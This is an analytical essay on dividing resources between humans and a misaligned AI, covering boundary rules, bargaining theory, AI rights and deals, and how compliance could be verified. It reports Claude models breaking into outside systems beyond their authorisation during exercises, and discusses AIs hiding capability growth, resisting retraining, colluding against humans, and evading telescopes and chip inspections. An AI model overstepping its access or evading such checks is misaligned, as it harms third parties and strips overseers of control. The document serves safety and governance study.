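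A rule to respect people's boundaries has an advantage over a rule about place, because the boundaries move with the people. If people moved to the Moon, the AI would have to leave them alone there too.

It handles shade less well. Dim sunlight reaches people through the same channels as bright sunlight, so shade need not cause infiltration. Critch's account does require the environment to stay hospitable enough for a living system to survive, and a famine would violate that requirement. But the AI would have to predict how its collectors affected harvests, as it would with an impact penalty.

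David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as davidad, hopes to use boundaries to write down rules against doing harm and disrespecting people's autonomy. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, he agrees that protecting boundaries wouldn't be enough for safety, and that things like clean air and water would probably need separate rules. Shade and heat would need such rules too. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* reports that he thinks these rules could stop an AI from letting people die of violence or pandemics, but not of cancer, which develops inside a person's boundary. The post also expresses doubt that any finite set of rules would be enough.

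Consent is another difficulty. A surgeon's knife crosses a patient's boundary, and an overzealous protector might block the operation. Critch would allow crossings that respect the other side's decisions, but Dalrymple doesn't yet see how to express this mathematically. A reader of the exchange asks how much of a toxin someone can give another person before it counts as a violation, since everyone breathes out carbon dioxide. An AI that sends a little heat to everyone on Earth raises the same question, and somebody would have to set the limit.

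### How current models treat limits

No one has tested whether an AI would keep to the asteroid belt, but there is evidence on how models treat limits in computer networks. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

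The company found that the models tended to disregard or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and were willing to risk harm to finish a task. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. When researchers replayed the case with stronger signs that the surroundings were real, the model admitted more often that it might do harm, but still went ahead unless the evidence was unambiguous.

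Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised it was dealing with a real company but assumed the exercise included that company. In replays, it went on to interact with the company's system about 69% of the time. Evidence that the company was real reduced this only to 67%. A notice on the system forbidding access reduced it to 23%, nearly all of it just reading, and telling the model directly that access was prohibited reduced it to zero. This suggests that designers should state a boundary explicitly rather than expect a model to work it out, though the test covered only one model in one situation.

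Anthropic also built simulated exercises that a model couldn't complete within the rules. The first row gives the share of each model's 150 runs in which it did something severely harmful, such as breaking into a third party's system. The second row covers other coding tasks, which the model could complete only by getting past the limits of its test environment.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
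|---|---|---|---|
| Severely harmful act | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Attempt to cross the limits | 59% | 15% | 0% |

The newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did better, but the rates are hard to interpret. The software running the harmful-act test tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. The two newer models did severe harm only when they said their surroundings were fake, which was true in these tests. Anthropic suspects that training mostly in simulations may make models too ready to assume they are in one. This could be a serious problem for an AI bound for the asteroids, since developers would have to use a simulated Earth to train it to protect the real one.

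Training can make models keep to limits more often. Anthropic has created tasks that are impossible to finish legitimately and rewards a model only for accepting failure. A version of Mythos 5 with more of this training averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, versus 4.1 for the released model. The company had left out some early tasks of this kind, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. Developers therefore already face a version of the choice of λ, between a system that oversteps and one that gives up too easily.

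A correct setup wouldn't have prevented every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

### What these tests can predict

The incidents are good evidence that an AI can cross a boundary without wanting territory. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. The models kept going because they had a task to finish, and an AI ordered to build as many collectors as possible might do the same.

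They are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence. A more capable system might judge more accurately where the line is and still decide to cross it, because it would have far more to gain. It might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. Anthropic expects this problem, and also expects that models' actions may become too sophisticated for its tests to simulate. The first real test of whether the AI would leave enough sunlight for the Earth would come when it could first take a large share.

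Small failure rates are hard to rule out, even for a system that behaves the same way in tests and in use. If the system kept to its limits in all of 1,000 independent test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an AI that faced the same choice every day would exceed its limits about once a year.

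## Agreements with an AI over who gets what

Even if developers can't be sure that training has worked, they might give an AI a reason to keep to its region by agreeing with it on a division that it prefers to fighting. Political scientists have studied when such agreements hold between countries. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the point that because wars are costly, two rational countries should nearly always have a deal available that both prefer to fighting.

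In his example, two sides divide $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has a 50% chance of getting the whole sum. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each side on average, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

The same reasoning applies to an AI. Let everything at stake, from the Earth to the most distant galaxy anyone could reach, add up to 1. If the AI breaks the deal, it wins everything with probability p and otherwise gets nothing, and the conflict costs it c in damage and delay. Breaking the deal is then worth p − c, so the AI keeps the deal only if

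AI's share ≥ p − c

This assumes that the AI is indifferent between getting half for certain and having a 50% chance of getting everything. If h is the humans' share, the condition becomes h ≤ 1 − p + c.

### Half of everything, or a billionth

The table shows the least that a conflict must cost the AI for it to keep each of two deals.

| AI's chance of winning | Humans get one half | Humans get one billionth |
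|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 99.9999% | Just under 0.5 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.000000001 |

An AI that is certain to win a conflict with humans will leave them half of all resources only if fighting would make it lose half. Humans could hardly do that much damage, because most of the resources are in other galaxies. A human share of one billionth is much easier to protect. If the AI has at least a one-in-a-billion chance of losing, it will keep the deal even when fighting would destroy nothing. If it is certain to win, Ord's figures imply that a conflict delaying its expansion by five years would lose it enough resources to make keeping the deal worthwhile.

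Humans also have a minimum share they would accept. If they had an even chance of winning and would lose 0.2 by fighting, they would want at least 0.3, so they would accept a billionth only if the AI had almost won already.

By then, an AI may also lose less by fighting. If it could win in a week, it would lose only about one part in 260 billion to the delay, and would more than make up for that by taking the humans' one-billionth share.

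The AI may also gain something besides the humans' share. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that humans, if left alone, will build a rival AI that takes everything. Getting rid of that risk is worth a millionth of everything, a thousand times the humans' share. If g stands for this extra gain, the condition is

h + g ≤ 1 − p + c

and an AI that is sure to win now keeps the deal only if a conflict would delay it by about 5,000 years. Humans can't solve this by asking for less, because g is the same even if h is zero. They would have to give the AI less to fear, for instance by letting it check that they weren't building a rival.

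### When one side keeps getting stronger

A deal that suits both sides today can still fail if one side will later gain by breaking it and can't bind itself now to keep it. This is called a commitment problem.

Suppose humans have a 90% chance of winning a conflict with an AI this year but only a 10% chance from next year on, and that each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of everything by fighting. Fighting now is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to the humans. Fighting next year will be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so the AI will be able to demand everything. If humans value each year 5% less than the one before, this year makes up only 5% of the total value. Even if the AI gave them everything this year, waiting would be worth only 0.05, so they do better to attack now. A permanent deal that gave humans 85% would be better for both sides than fighting, but the AI would have no reason to keep it next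 year.

Neither side in this example is mistaken about the other's strength or motives. As Fearon points out, the weakening side attacks because it fears the terms it will have to accept later, and it may not expect the other side to attack. If the other side is an AI, attacking it could mean switching it off. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to hide how fast it was improving.

Partition makes the problem worse because the resources the AI receives also make it stronger. Powell (2006) describes a similar difficulty for countries bargaining over places that affect their future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights during the Six-Day War of 1967. The asteroid belt would be an extreme case. If the AI's industry there doubled every year, it would be about a thousand times larger after a decade.

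Fearon notes that a rising country can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up some sources of its new strength. An AI might similarly accept a limit on its growth, or let humans keep control of the factories that make its chips. Humans could also hand over the asteroids a few at a time, so that the AI had more to gain from the next ones than from breaking the deal. But this would work only until the last handover, or until the AI could take the rest by force.

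A large advantage in striking first can rule out a deal even if neither side is getting stronger. Suppose each side would win everything 70% of the time if it struck first, but would lose the equivalent of 10% of the total by fighting. Either side could then expect 60% of the total from a surprise attack, and no division gives both sides that much. Distance might help if an attack from the asteroids took months to arrive and people could see it coming.

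### Contracts and property for AI systems

A treaty dividing the solar system would be very hard to enforce. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out that if one side broke a contract not to destroy the other, the destroyed side could not sue. They propose giving AI systems the right to make much smaller contracts instead.

Salib and Goldstein consider a roughly human-level AI whose goals differ from its owner's. Under today's law, the company that owns such an AI can switch it off or retrain it. A company will want to replace an AI that shares 40% of its goals with one that shares 80%, so the AI has a reason to resist. If it resists, humans have even more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if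 neither attacked.

Threatening the AI with punishment does little to deter it, because it already expects to be switched off. They also think a legal right not to be switched off would not be enough. The AI couldn't rely on humans to keep honouring that right as AI improved, and the right would benefit the AI only at humans' expense.

Trade can benefit both humans and AIs. An AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing time to use for its own goals. To make such trades, an AI needs the right to make contracts, own what it earns and sue anyone who damages its property. Corporations already have these rights. A court can enforce each small contract, and a side that attacks the other loses all the trades they could have made later.

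The table illustrates the argument with invented numbers for the AI's payoffs. The humans' payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| What the AI does | If humans keep the peace | If humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the peace without trade | 50 | 0 |
| Keeps the peace and trades | 100 | 0 |
| Attacks | 70 | 20 |

Without trade, an AI does better by attacking, whether or not humans attack. Trade makes peace the better choice for the AI as long as humans keep the peace too. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so peace requires each side to expect it from the other.

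Property rights would also give the AI something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines. Salib and Goldstein don't claim that these rights would prevent every conflict, and they suggest adding legal duties for AI systems.

Their argument counts against a complete separation. An AI that lived on asteroids and never traded with Earth would lose no trade by attacking it. Regular trade across the boundary, as across most national borders, gives the AI more reason to keep the peace. It also gives the AI more ways to influence people, including buying their land, a possibility that worried Tegmark.

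### A superintelligence that no court can punish

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) considers an AI that is too strong for any legal system to restrain. He assumes that it gives no weight to human welfare and wants as many resources as it can get. In his example, the AI needs zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. The AI would buy the zinc if a government could punish theft, so Thompson then examines the case where no government can.

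In his first case, several equally strong AIs each control an area, and people can move between them. If the local AI steals everything, some people leave and take their future production with them. It may therefore do better to "skim", taking little enough that they stay. Let S be what it gets by stealing everything once, s what it gets in each later period after people have left, and T what it gets each period by skimming. It skims if

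δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

where δ is the value it puts on getting something next period rather than now. Suppose it could steal 100 tonnes of zinc this year and 20 a year afterwards, or skim 40 every year. It skims if δ is at least 60/80, or 0.75. An AI that values things 1% less for each year of waiting has a δ of about 0.99, so it would skim.

If people can't leave, because one AI controls everything or the AIs work together, the same formula holds for a different reason. People who lose all their zinc have little reason to produce more, so a patient AI taxes them but leaves them enough that they keep producing. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers suggest designing AI systems to care only about the near future, to stop them seeking power. Thompson warns that this could make a strong AI more likely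 to steal everything.

In Thompson's last case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. Humans can protect themselves by producing just enough to live on, since the AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance. Thompson bases this on Peter Leeson's research on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If the AI is too impatient to pay, it ignores the humans, and they stay poor.

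Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But the AI he describes can't remove the people and run the mines itself. If its own machines could produce 60 tonnes a year from the same land, a patient AI would prefer that to a tax of 40 tonnes.

### Whether human work would be worth buying

Thompson, like Salib and Goldstein, answers that humans could keep a comparative advantage, meaning they could do some jobs while giving up less other work than an AI would. Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or make 20 repairs in an hour, while a person can produce one design or make five repairs. The AI is better at both, but it gives up five designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. The AI therefore gains by trading anything less than five designs for each repair the person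 makes.

This gives the AI a reason to trade with people who already have land and food, but not necessarily a reason to leave them the land. The world has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that area and converting a fifth of the sunlight would produce an average of roughly 75 kilowatts, about 750 times the power a human body uses. An AI short of energy on Earth would compare a person's work with what 75 kilowatts of machinery could do, and it could build more machines whenever it needed more workers. An AI with plenty of energy in space would gain less from the land, but it would probably also need the person's work less.

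Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect. He suggests that humans could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more reason they have to find a way to pay. This could apply to an AI whose solar collectors shade the Earth, but people might still have nothing the AI would accept.

Even if Thompson's argument works, it doesn't support partition. Under Thompson's arrangement, humans survive because the AI takes part of what they produce every year, whereas partition is supposed to leave their resources alone.

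### Offers to AI systems that can't yet win

Humans have much more to offer an AI while they still control the computers. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris, proposes paying misaligned AI systems that work against their developers but have less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Developers will probably replace such an AI soon, perhaps with a model that has different goals, so a deal with humans may be its best chance of getting anything it wants.

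The company would give money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. In return, the AI would show how it was misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report security holes it knew about. The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the agreement. The foundation could then pay for anything harmless, such as computing time for the AI to work out what it values.

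In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025), Lukas Finnveden, who also works at Redwood Research, discusses offers of several sizes:

| Offer | What humans would get |
|---|---|
| $1 billion, for any use that doesn't make a takeover more likely | Convincing evidence that the AI is misaligned |
| 10% of the company's shares, set aside for payments to AIs | Cooperation from its AI systems |
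| Half of all future resources | No attempt to take over |

The last offer, half of everything, is worth much less than half to the AI. Finnveden supposes that humans would keep such a promise half of the time and that the AI would halve that chance again because it couldn't trust what it saw. The AI would then value the offer at 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5% of everything, enough to dissuade it from attempting a takeover with a 10% chance of success. Finnveden hesitates to recommend giving up so much.

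Some AIs might be content with a millionth of the universe. Finnveden thinks they would probably get that much without a promise, because it would only take one person in a thousand giving them a thousandth of his or her resources out of gratitude. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests giving an AI what it wants when that takes few resources, so that it can concentrate on helping with safety work.

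Finnveden also roughly estimates that the offer of shares would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about 0.14 percentage points. He allows for the chance that AIs aren't misaligned, or that they cooperate anyway, and warns against taking the figure at face value.

Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes a small trial. Ryan Greenblatt and Anthropic's Kyle Fish let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do, and in some versions offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It took the deal more than 75% of the time, and they made the donations. But the money had no more effect than an offer to pass its objections on to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The trial suggests that a model may respond to having its objections passed on, but it is only weak evidence that payment matters.

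Payment could encourage bad behaviour. Transformer points out that an AI offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might scheme more to have evidence to sell. Salib adds that his own proposal may not suit an AI that confesses, because its developers would probably retrain it or keep it out of use, so it would miss the benefits of later trade.

### Deals with one AI when others are coming

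An agreement with today's AI doesn't bind the next one, which may have different goals and far more power. Redwood Research's proposal allows for this by having the early AI help humans make its successors safe. The early AI then receives what it was promised in a future that humans still control. Humans also have an advantage over the successors as partners for the early AI, because humans already exist and can discuss terms.

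Developers may have only a short time to make such deals. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (2026) describes a jump in capability from an AI that its developer can control without a deal to one that the developer couldn't pay off even with $100 billion. If AI improves that quickly, a deal may never be both useful and possible.

It may also be unclear who has agreed. Developers run many copies of a model at once, and a copy that accepts an offer in one conversation won't automatically remember it in another. Redwood Research suggests training the model on documents about the deal. If a partition lasted centuries, the AI would also have to pass its promise to every successor it built in the asteroid belt, where Moravec expected machines to keep redesigning themselves.

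Several AIs with different goals may be easier to bargain with than one. Suppose ten AIs working together had a 50% chance of taking over, and each was equally likely to end up in charge. Each could then expect 5% of everything. If each thought humans had a 50% chance of keeping their promises, humans could win one over by offering it a little more than 10%, and that AI might expose the others. A single AI with the same chance of success would expect 50%, so humans would have to offer it everything. Finnveden therefore thinks deals are most promising when AIs don't share goals and find it hard to cooperate.

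Once AIs were powerful, rival AIs could help enforce a partition by punishing any AI that crossed the boundary. This would raise c, the loss from breaking the deal. But the AIs could also agree to divide the humans' share among themselves. If humans had half of everything and ten equal AIs had the rest, each AI could double its holdings from 5% to 10%.

### Whether humans would keep their word

An AI has good reasons to doubt human promises. Developers routinely test models in invented situations, and an offer of payment for confessing could be another test. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* reports that researchers can already plant false beliefs in a model by training it on tens of thousands of made-up documents, and that this seems to work at least as well on larger models. Even if humans did pay, they could take the money back once they had what they wanted,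 since an AI can't own property or go to court.

The post still argues that trust is possible. An AI that does research on AI has to understand the field to be useful, so it may be able to judge how hard evidence would be to fake. If faking it would cost more than paying the AI, the offer is probably real. The post also recommends payments that the AI can check soon and nobody can reverse. Finnveden and two colleagues have proposed that companies mark genuine statements to their models with an "honest" tag, and compensate models they have deceived in tests. But a company that stops lying to its models can no longer run some of the tests it uses to check whether they are safe.

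These methods suit an offer of money or computing time better than an offer of territory, which AI companies have no authority to give. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty also bars countries from claiming asteroids. Governments would have to change the treaty or agree on an exception, and then keep their promise for as long as the AI needed the asteroids. Fearon's model suggests they would be most tempted to break it early on, while they could still defeat the AI but it was growing stronger every year.

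## Checking that an AI stays in its region

An agreement with an AI is more useful if people can verify it, which means having evidence besides the AI's word to check whether the AI is keeping it. Suppose an agreement lets an AI use one terawatt, about twenty times the power data centres used in 2024, to run machines at 30 AU, but only for mathematics. People then have to check the machines' location, power use and purpose. Telescopes can help with the first two but not the purpose, because machines using a terawatt give off the same heat whether they are doing mathematics or designing weapons.

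### A terawatt at 30 AU

Waste heat is the hardest evidence for an AI to hide. *Technosignatures in the Thermal Infrared* (2019) points out that waste heat lasts as long as the technology that produces it, and that astronomers already collect much of the data needed to look for it.

If the machines radiate evenly in all directions, their terawatt has spread over a sphere 30 AU in radius by the time it reaches the Earth:

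10¹² / (4π × (4.49 × 10¹²)²) ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ W/m²

Astronomers measure how much of this arrives at each frequency, in janskys (1 jansky is 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre per hertz). If the radiators were at 300 K, about 12 millijanskys (mJy) would arrive at a wavelength of 12 micrometres. NASA's WISE telescope, which mapped the whole sky in 2010, could detect 1 mJy at that wavelength, according to *The Wide-field Infrared Survey Explorer (WISE)* (2010). It could therefore have easily detected the terawatt, or anything above about 90 gigawatts.

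A room-temperature source emitting a terawatt at 30 AU would be easy to tell from a rock. A black ball 920 kilometres across would also emit a terawatt there, just from absorbed sunlight, but at 51 K it would emit almost nothing at 12 micrometres. Anything at room temperature that far from the Sun needs its own power source. The source would also move across the sky by about two degrees a year, which rules out a star or a galaxy.

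An AI could make detection harder by running its radiators colder. *The Steppenwolf* (2011), a paper on planets drifting between the stars, gives a formula for the peak strength of the heat from a cold, distant body:

S = 108 mJy × T³R² / d²

T is its temperature in kelvins, R its radius in Earth radii and d its distance in AU. For a fixed power, R² is proportional to 1/T⁴, so S is proportional to 1/T. Cooling the radiators from 300 K to 60 K makes the peak five times stronger, about 69 mJy, but it also moves the peak to a wavelength of about 85 micrometres, where all-sky surveys are much less sensitive. *Searching for giant planets in the outer Solar System* (Sedgwick and Serjeant, 2022) used the two main surveys, from the IRAS and AKARI satellites. The table compares their limits with the terawatt.

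| Radiators | Strength at the Earth | Survey limit | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K, all directions | 12 mJy at 12 µm | 1 mJy (WISE, 2010) | Yes |
| 60 K, all directions | 58 mJy at 60 µm | 200 mJy (IRAS, 1983) | No |
| 60 K, all directions | 69 mJy at 90 µm | 440 mJy (AKARI, 2006–07) | No |
| 300 K, facing away from the Sun | Almost nothing | 1 mJy (WISE, 2010) | No |

A telescope that stares at one spot can detect much fainter sources than a survey can. The Herschel space telescope could detect sources as faint as about 2 mJy before faint background galaxies blurred together, but astronomers would have to know where to point it. Cold radiators also have to be enormous. Radiating a terawatt at 60 K takes about 1.4 million square kilometres of radiator.

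An AI could hide more easily by aiming its heat away from the Earth. Seen from 30 AU, the Earth is never more than about 2° from the Sun, so a radiator that faces away from the Sun also faces away from us. This works best for an AI with its own nuclear fuel. A solar-powered one would need 660,000 square kilometres of collectors facing the Sun, and therefore the Earth. By *The Steppenwolf*'s estimate for reflected sunlight, the survey telescope at the Rubin Observatory in Chile could detect those collectors unless they reflected less than roughly 0.02% of the light.

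People would need telescopes beyond a hidden radiator to see its hot side. If four were spaced evenly around an orbit at 60 AU, at least one would always have a view of that side. The AI could then tilt its radiators out of the plane of the planets, so people would also need telescopes above and below the plane. This is possible but would take decades to set up with today's rockets, and the telescopes would have to be in place before anyone relied on them.

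In the asteroid belt, the AI's heat would be much stronger at the Earth, but so is the natural heat from asteroids. A black asteroid 80 kilometres across absorbs a terawatt of sunlight and radiates it as heat, so a one-gigawatt base on it would add only a thousandth. Observers would need to know each asteroid's normal heat in advance and watch for changes. An agreement could make this easier by limiting the AI to small asteroids, where its heat would stand out.

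### What searches for alien industry have found

Astronomers have looked for this kind of heat around other stars, but some kinds of star can be mistaken for a swarm. Carrigan (2008), in *IRAS-based Whole-Sky Upper Limit on Dyson Spheres*, searched a catalogue of 250,000 infrared sources covering 96% of the sky. A complete swarm around a Sun-like star would have been detectable up to about 1,000 light years away, a region with about a million such stars. After he removed the kinds of star that resemble a swarm, very few candidates remained, all of them ambiguous.

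Other astronomers used WISE to check 100,000 galaxies for heat from galaxy-wide civilisations, according to *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018). None of the galaxies gave off more than 85% of its starlight as heat. About 50 could have given off more than half of theirs that way, presumably because newborn stars were warming their dust.

Project Hephaistos, a search based in Sweden, checked about five million stars and reported seven Dyson sphere candidates in 2024. One turned out to be a star with a distant galaxy almost directly behind it. WISE's images are so blurred at long wavelengths that the two looked like a single warm object. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the other six candidates and three newer ones. It found strong signs of the same problem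 in two, weaker signs in five, and nothing obvious in the remaining two.

Objects in the solar system move across the sky, which soon distinguishes them from background galaxies. But movement is less helpful for identifying cold sources. Sedgwick and Serjeant looked for undiscovered planets more than 700 AU away by comparing two surveys made 23 years apart. They found 535 pairs of sources, each of which might have been a single planet that had moved. All of them were in or close to wisps of interstellar dust, which probably produced the signals. If an AI hid a cold radiator in front of such dust, a survey might record it and astronomers might reasonably ignore it.

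### Underground and under the sea

Deep rock is harder to check than the outer solar system, because heat from a machine one kilometre down would take longer to reach the surface than any agreement is likely to last. A very large AI would be detectable where it piped its heat to the surface, but a 100-megawatt one could store its heat in the rock for decades.

Seismometers can pick up blasting and drilling, but a finished data centre is much quieter. Its transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and in ordinary rock a vibration at that frequency loses roughly two-thirds of its strength every couple of kilometres, so seismometers would have to be close by to detect it.

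Gravity is slightly weaker above a hole. A spherical cavern reduces it by

Δg = (4/3)πGρR³ / z²

where G is the gravitational constant, ρ the density of the missing rock, R the cavern's radius and z its depth. A cavern 100 metres across and one kilometre down reduces gravity directly overhead by about one part in 100 million. Good instruments can measure this, but losing 20 centimetres of groundwater has about the same effect. At three kilometres the signal is nine times weaker.

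A nuclear reactor also gives off antineutrinos, particles that pass almost freely through rock and any shielding. By a rough calculation, a 1,000-tonne detector would record about nine a day from a reactor ten kilometres away that produced a gigawatt of heat. At 100 kilometres it would record one every two or three weeks, and natural antineutrinos from the rock would be about as common. Inspectors would therefore need some idea of where to look, and they couldn't use this method to detect geothermal or fusion power.

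The seabed raises similar problems. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, imagine a country hiding the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips underwater. They would use 150 to 200 megawatts. A current passing over them would warm by roughly

ΔT = P / (C·v·w·h)

where P is the power, C the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree (about four million joules), v the speed of the current, w the width of the site and h the depth of water that the heat mixes into. If the site is 100 metres wide and the heat mixes into ten metres of water, a current of 0.17 metres per second keeps the warming from 200 megawatts down to 0.3 °C. That is within the sea's natural variation, and most coastal currents are faster. Underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometres to hear the transformers,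 and ships and wind farms hum at the same pitch.

Teague and colleagues conclude that the best chance to catch such a site is while someone is building or repairing it. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and satellites can track them. Construction also exposes underground sites, since digging a cavern 100 metres across leaves about 1.4 million tonnes of rock to dispose of. But builders can disguise the digging as mining, and staff can easily reach the machines afterwards, so Teague and colleagues think a country would be more likely to cheat underground. An AI that had already settled in deep rock with permission would be even harder to check, because it could extend its tunnels from inside and use the waste rock to fill old ones.

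### From detection to response

The four-hour signal delay from 30 AU matters much less than how often anyone observes the region. The WISE infrared space telescope took six months to cover the sky once, and its longer-wavelength detectors worked for less than a year.

People could also ask the machines to prove where they are. If a reply arrives after a time t, the sender is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. This could show that a chip is still in a particular city, but not that an AI is still at 30 AU, because a machine on the Moon could wait eight hours before answering. Radio telescopes could instead measure the distance from how the direction of the signal shifts as the Earth goes round the Sun. But they would locate only the machine that answered, and the AI might have others.

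Verification usually works by detecting violations, as Scher (2024) explains in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, but detecting a violation doesn't stop it. Suppose telescopes can spot a forbidden factory at 30 AU once it uses 90 gigawatts, and the factory doubles in size every year. If the next survey is six months away, governments debate for a year and a spacecraft takes 12 years to get there, as Voyager 2 did, the factory will have grown for another 13.5 years and will be using about 50 times as much power as humanity does now.

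To respond effectively if an AI left its region, humans would have to prepare in advance. They could threaten to end trade. A cutoff would take effect within hours, but it would matter only if the AI needed something from them. They could also station weapons near the AI, which would let them respond faster but give each side more reason to strike first.

### Checking computers on Earth

A partition also requires checking the human side of the boundary, where the AI might have left copies of itself. Researchers have studied a similar problem for treaties that would limit AI development, and their proposals are the most detailed work on checking what computers are used for.

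*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks. They have to confirm that the computing a country declares follows the rules, and that the country has no large-scale computing it hasn't declared. The paper describes six methods that could each provide separate evidence. The table shows what would happen to each method in a region run by an AI.

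| Method | On Earth | In the AI's region |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run | Works only if humans can trust the chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips | The AI could tamper with them |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measured use has to match declared use | The AI could tamper with them |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | No human staff |
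| Interviews | Staff answer inspectors' questions | No human staff |
| National intelligence | Spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Mostly telescopes and intercepted messages |

The methods that rely on staff are the closest to being ready, but they fail completely at sites where no humans work. The chip features and sensors need years of development even for use on Earth. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a network tap that would record the traffic of a declared data centre but isn't designed to find undeclared ones.

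*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judges that countries can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after five years of serious effort. This estimate rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites. In the meantime, countries could use ordinary inspections, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates as usable now, though they take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring.

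MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would gather AI chips into declared facilities, so that inspectors could more easily see what the chips were doing or confirm that they were switched off. Like many arms control treaties, the draft also forbids countries from interfering with each other's satellites and other means of observation. A partition would need the same rule for the AI, which could otherwise blind or jam the telescopes watching it.

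Small data centres are the hardest to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips, because these need unusually large cooling equipment for their size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container that looks ordinary from the outside. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice if someone is actively hiding it. They also estimate that after a thorough attempt to trace the owners of the world's 20 million or so AI chips, on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for.

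This may be tolerable for a treaty on AI development, since training a leading model takes far more than a hundred chips. But running a copy takes far fewer, so an AI that had officially moved to the asteroids could leave a working copy in a container, and no method described here would reliably find it.

Tracking new chips is more promising, because only a few companies can make advanced ones and inspectors could follow each chip from the factory. Tracking would stop working in space once an AI had its own chip factory there, but it could still help on Earth if inspectors also checked everything that arrived from space.

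### What changes in orbit

Satellites are easy to count and track with radar and telescopes, but hard to inspect. The area of their solar panels limits how much power they can use. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, would also require operators to publish how many satellites they have, where they orbit and how well they can manoeuvre.

If nobody visits the satellites for repairs, as Forethought assumes, inspectors are unlikely to visit either, and would have to examine each satellite before launch. Nobody could secretly add chips later without another launch, which is an advantage over a building on the ground. The operator could still change the software at any time.

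Stopping a satellite in time is also difficult. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) describes data centres that run on their own for 86 minutes of each orbit, and finds that none of the platforms it surveys can check the AI's decisions in real time. Laser links between satellites could shorten those periods, but people would then depend on the same network they might need to shut down.

### The Outer Space Treaty

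The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the main law that already applies. It binds countries, and its drafters had governments' rockets and bases in mind. Five of its articles are directly relevant to a partition.

| Article | Rule | Gap for AI |
|---|---|---|
| II | No country may claim any part of space as its territory, including by using or occupying it | Countries can't grant a region to an AI, and an AI isn't a country |
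| VI | Countries are responsible for their companies' activities in space and must authorise and supervise them | Nobody may be responsible for an AI without an owner |
| VIII | The country that registers a launched object keeps jurisdiction and control over it | Machines made from asteroid metal were never launched |
| IX | Countries must consider each other's interests and consult before activities that might interfere with others' work in space | There are no limits on shade or heat at the Earth |
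| XII | Countries may visit each other's bases and vehicles on the Moon and other bodies, with notice and on a reciprocal basis | Satellites and free-floating collectors aren't included |

Article II of the Outer Space Treaty already applies to companies' plans for data centres in orbit. The Space Review notes that no country can claim an orbit by using it. An AI could occupy an asteroid under a country's supervision, but that country couldn't promise that others would stay away.

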